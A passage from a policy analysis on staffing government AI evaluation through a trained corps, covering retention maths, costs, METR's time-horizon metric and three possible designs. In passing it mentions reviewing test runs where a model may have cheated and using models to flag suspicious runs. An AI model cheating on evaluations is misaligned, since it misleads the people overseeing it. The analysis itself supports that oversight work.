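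An expert buyer can check a contractor's work by repeating only some of its tests. Suppose a contractor delivers 30 tests, 3 of them badly run. If officials repeat 6 at random, they have about a 50% chance of including at least one bad test. If they repeat 12, the chance rises to about 80%. They can do better by choosing the tests with the most surprising results. This takes a much smaller team than running all 30 would, but its members must be at least as good at elicitation as the contractor, or they will repeat the contractor's mistakes.

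They also have to keep practising. An official who spends three years managing contracts will lose touch with how the newest models behave and gradually start relying on the contractor's explanations. A government that buys most of its evaluations should therefore have its own staff do some of the testing, including some of the hardest, even when a contractor could do it more cheaply.

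## What the cases share, where they differ and what a corps would take

The table compares the corps and training programmes with the bodies that already evaluate AI systems. A dash means the column does not apply or there is no good figure. For bodies without a regular intake, the fourth column gives total staff.

| Case | Training | Obligation | Yearly intake | Usual stay | Pay against industry | Access | Legal authority | Guard against capture |
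|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps des Mines | About 3 years, after Polytechnique | 10 years to the school, 8 to the corps | 18 | 6–12 years in post for most leavers | Similar at first, about 60% by the forties | By law, for inspectors | Held by the regulators they work for | Nuclear regulator separate from industry ministry |
| Naval Reactors | About 9 months | 2–5 years | – | Long careers for some | – | As the customer | Approves or rejects designs | Temporary postings at contractors |
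| NRC resident inspectors | Courses, then an apprenticeship | – | – | Up to 7 years at a site | – | By law | Fines, shutdowns | Limit on years at one site |
| EIS | 2 years, mostly on the job | None afterwards | 40–47 | 2 years | Under half, for doctors | Through health departments | – | – |
| CyberCorps | Up to 3 years | Same length as the scholarship | About 400 | Poorly recorded | – | – | – | – |
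| Talpiot | 3¼ years | About 6 more years | 50 | Until 27 or 28 | – | – | – | – |
| AISI | Recruits arrive trained | None | Over 100 technical staff | – | £65,000–£145,000; some gave up millions | Voluntary | None | Chair sold his shares in a developer |
| CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026) | Recruits arrive trained | None | Probably under 70 staff | – | Limit just under $200,000 | Voluntary | None | Federal conflict-of-interest rules |
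| US Tech Force | Courses from companies | 1–2 years | About 500 in 11 months | Too early to tell | $150,000–$200,000 | – | – | Weak: managers keep unvested shares |
| EU AI Office | Recruits arrive trained | None | About 36 on the most capable models | – | Rigid EU scales | By law | Fines, withdrawal orders | Can appoint its own experts |
| METR | Recruits arrive trained | None | About 30 staff | – | – | Voluntary | None | Takes no payment from developers |

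Training time depends mostly on how qualified recruits already are. Talpiot and the French corps choose people at 18 to 23 and train them for years. Naval Reactors trains strong graduates for about nine months, and the EIS puts doctors and scientists to work after a month. A government that recruited good engineers could have new evaluators within a year, but one that started with school-leavers would wait at least three years.

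Naval Reactors and the NRC owe their access and powers to the Navy's purchases and to the law, not to good training. Among the AI bodies, the European AI Office can demand a model and fine its developer but has only about three dozen people to do it, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff but cannot compel anyone. A corps supplies only people, one of the four parts of capacity, so it might do the most good at the European AI Office.

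The programmes that find their members a first job are fairly small, perhaps because a ministry can find 50 good first jobs a year much more easily than 400.

The last column is the weakest. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, distinguishes three kinds of regulatory capture. Materialist capture works through money and job offers. Cultural capture works through loyalty, status and a shared group identity. In information capture, a regulator depends on evidence that the company has selected. Selling shares helps with the first kind and moving inspectors between sites helps with the second, but neither would have caught the altered files at Creusot Forge or the misleading pictures of Davis-Besse. A regulator guards against information capture by doing its own checks, which takes staff. The brief also finds that understaffed regulators rely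 more on the companies they oversee. This is one of the better arguments for a corps, or for any other way of adding evaluators.

### The size and cost of a corps

Suppose, for illustration, that a government wants 200 evaluators, about twice AISI's technical staff. Once as many people join each year as leave, the size of the staff is

yearly entrants × completion rate × mean years served.

If 80% of entrants complete their training and then serve three years on average, each entrant provides 2.4 years of service, and the government needs about 83 entrants a year. If they serve eight years, each provides 6.4 years, and the government needs about 31 a year.

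A class of 31 seems manageable, but a class of 83 would be well above Talpiot's intake, and far fewer people have heard of this work than of Talpiot's.

But the smaller class would take longer to build up the staff. With a three-year course, 31 entrants a year would produce 25 evaluators a year, and the corps would reach 200 ten years after it opened. With 83 entrants a year, it would reach 200 in five years. The eight-year stay is also a guess. If people left after four years, a corps planned for 200 would have 100.

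Paying 200 evaluators £145,000 each would cost £29 million a year before pensions and computing. That salary is the top of the scale in the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement of September 2026, so a team with junior members would cost less. Employer's pension contributions, which the institute pays only on base salary, would add about £4.3 million. Training at £100,000 a head, roughly the average CyberCorps award, would cost the state £8.3 million a year if evaluators stayed three years and £3.1 million if they stayed eight.

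Computing could cost more than all of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at customer prices. If 200 evaluators used as much on 220 days a year, it would cost $106 million, or about £79 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is more than AISI's whole annual budget of about £66 million. Public supercomputers would not help much, because the leading closed models run on their developers' machines.

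Evaluators might need far less computing power than OpenAI's researchers do, and developers sometimes provide it free, as they do for METR, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. But a government whose evaluators relied on free credits would give the companies another way to limit what it tests.

### When a service obligation holds

An evaluator with an outside offer has to weigh the extra pay against the debt and against how much they like the job. Let P be the extra pay per year, T the years left to serve, D the repayment, and V the yearly sum that the work is worth to them beyond its salary. They will leave if

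P × T > D + V × T.

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, or nearly $400,000 (about £300,000). That is about £155,000 a year more than AISI's top salary, so P is £155,000 and the extra pay over three years is £465,000. If the debt were £99,000, again about the average CyberCorps award, the evaluator would stay only if the work was worth at least £122,000 a year to them.

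That overstates the temptation a little, because people repay debt from after-tax pay. At a marginal tax rate of 47%, the three years of extra pay come to about £246,000, and the work needs to be worth only £49,000 a year after tax. But for a senior researcher with an offer of $1 million, the same debt equals about two months of extra pay before tax.

The new employer can also pay the debt. A company willing to offer £300,000 a year can probably afford another £99,000, plus the tax on it. D then no longer affects the evaluator's decision, and the obligation works like a transfer fee in football. The state can use the money to train a replacement, but that person won't be ready to run next month's test.

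A debt of £465,000 would keep more people in the corps, but it would also deter applicants, and a court might refuse to enforce a sum so far above the cost of the training. A bonus for finishing the term would be easier on recruits than a debt, but a company could match that too.

So retention has to depend mostly on V. AISI has recruited people who gave up far more than £155,000 a year, without any service obligation. The work was evidently worth that much to them when they joined, though it may be worth less once they have children or a mortgage. A modest debt would still discourage people who only want the free training. It should shrink with each year served and lapse if the state has no job to offer.

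### Whether training can keep up with AI

A three-year course might prepare its students for models that are out of use by the time they graduate. People usually quantify this worry with METR's time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. If that chance is

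p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

for a task that takes a person t hours, where a and b are the numbers that best fit the results, the chance is 50% when t = e^(a/b). That value is the 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

The horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would double nine times during a three-year course, reaching 512 hours, and one and a half times during a six-month course, reaching just under three hours.

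These figures measure how much the models change, not how fast an evaluator's skills go out of date. A confidence interval means the same thing whether the model can do an hour's work or three months' work, and a habit of checking the network before a run becomes more valuable as models improve. But a trick for stopping one model from giving up halfway may be useless with the next. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly evaluators' skills go out of date, but an institute could do it fairly easily by giving someone back from a year's leave the same model and tasks as a colleague who had stayed, then comparing the scores each got from the model.

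Doublings in task length also differ in how much difficulty they add. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

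METR has had trouble measuring the newest models because it needs tasks that a model fails to find the model's limit, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart.

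Choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizon estimates by up to 20%, and older models' by less. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the report on that update, warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

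METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Inside OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Progress was fast, but it started from a much lower level than METR's figures might lead an official to expect. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such forecasts and real work is widening. He relies on companies' internal data, which measure different tasks in different ways, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

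An evaluator who can only run last year's tests is of little use once the best models pass them. A government therefore needs the scarcer people who can invent a harder test and explain what it fails to measure.

### Four ways to keep skills current

A school could concentrate on skills that last. METR's account of its work suggests that these are a large part of the job. An evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory be done in a day but in practice take at least one or two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR also follows a rule that statisticians have used for decades. It adjusts the agent program on one small set of tasks and measures the model on another, so that it does not tune the program to the test.

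The tools are becoming more standard too. In January METR (2026) moved its evaluations from its own software to Inspect, the framework AISI developed, so a student who learned Inspect could use it at either organisation.

But somebody still has to choose and adjust the agent program for each new model, and a mistake at that stage spoils every later step. A school could teach the procedure and some old examples, but graduates would need to keep learning, and governments rarely plan for that. Ballesteros (2025, *Learning as infrastructure*) argues that the state can no longer rely on expertise that officials acquire once, and that it should budget for and schedule learning as it would any other utility. The AI Security Institute offers its staff five days a year for learning and development, or about 2% of their working time. Most of their learning presumably happens during tests, but a corps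 whose members had less daily contact with new models would need to set aside much more time.

A quicker approach is to retrain experienced engineers in about six months. Government technology jobs seem to attract plenty of candidates. The US Energy Department had more than 100 applicants for one software post and around 175 for a data science post, both advertised through Tech Force, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department taps Tech Force for development skills*. The department had wanted ten developers but scaled back its plans because of budget constraints. It was also waiting for a certified specialist to classify one of the posts. A six-month course saves little time if permission to hire takes a year. The number of applicants is also weak evidence of how many could learn to evaluate a frontier model.

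Governments could also send evaluators to work at developers for a while. The case for this has grown stronger because the most capable models may now spend months inside a company before anyone else sees them. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data in 2026 and saw test scores for three internal models, all more capable than any public model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from the public version of METR's report. An evaluator posted to a developer might likewise learn a great deal but be unable to share it with colleagues.

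The evidence on whether such postings corrupt people is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies that found companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness shows competence. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later join the industry become more sympathetic to it in their last year in office. Barring people from industry jobs for a time would reduce the temptation but might put off good applicants.

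Rotation also takes people away from testing. If every evaluator spent six months out of every three years at a developer, a corps would need 240 people to keep 200 testing. If each of them then avoided that developer's models for a year, about 80 would be barred from testing one developer's models at any time. An institute could manage this if the postings were spread evenly over five developers, since only 16 people would be barred from each developer's models. It would be much harder if most of the postings were at the same company.

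Finally, a government might automate routine testing and need fewer people. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have asked companies for software that would run tests continuously and write up the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026). They also want methods for designing new tests, which are harder to buy. METR already uses language models to flag suspicious runs, but people make the final decision.

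Automation seems to work best on the parts of the job that need the least judgement. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching one. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. That may soon change, because success rates on other research tasks have risen fast. Results may also be harder to trust if the model that checks them comes from the company being tested.

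Automation would make a corps smaller and its members harder to train. If routine work takes 60% of evaluators' time and automation halves it, the government would need 140 people instead of 200. They would spend a larger share of their time on the hardest work, for which training is weakest, and beginners would have fewer simple tests to practise on.

### Three possible designs

A school-based corps would resemble Talpiot. It might admit 31 students a year, teach them for three years and keep them for eight. The state could vet them for security clearances while they studied, and they would all learn the same rules for containing a model. But the corps would need ten years to reach full strength, and several governments would have the chance to cut its budget in that time. The plan would also depend heavily on how people test AI in the late 2030s. If much of the work were automated by then,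 the state would have promised careers to people it no longer needed.

A conversion corps would sit inside an existing institute such as AISI and recruit engineers, security specialists and laboratory scientists with some years of experience. They would work on live evaluations beside an experienced evaluator for six months, then serve three years. An institute with AISI's hundred technical staff could probably train 20 at a time. The EIS expects about four hours of direct supervision a week per trainee, so 20 trainees would need 80 hours a week, equivalent to two full-time staff. With two intakes a year and 80% completing the training, the corps would gain 32 evaluators a year and settle at about 96. Salaries would cost up to £14 million a year.

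These recruits would also be more experienced. Someone who joined the corps after seven years in security would have ten years' experience by the end of the term, which is the level AISI's hardest narrow cyber tasks require. A 21-year-old graduate of the school would leave before reaching that level.

The drawback is that a third of the corps would leave every year. Von Knebel warns that temporary experts can make a regulator more dependent on outsiders if it does not retain their knowledge. The institute would need a permanent core of supervisors, good records of failed tests, and an overlap between departing members and their replacements. It would also need most recruits to stay for the full three years. If they left after one, an institute that wanted 200 would have to find 250 a year.

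A reserve would be the cheapest of the three to maintain. If 200 specialists each worked the 38 days a year once proposed for the American civilian reserve, they would do as much work as about 35 full-time staff. They could be very useful after a serious incident if they had already practised together and held clearances, but they could not replace staff who test models all year.

The conversion corps looks like the best place to start. It could produce evaluators within a year of its first intake, and a government could end it after a few classes if it did not work. It would also supply members for a reserve, since people who finished their three years could stay on call. A small school might be worth adding later, mainly to teach security and containment to people who want long careers in government. It should wait until the institute knows how long its converted engineers stay and how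 much of their work can be automated.
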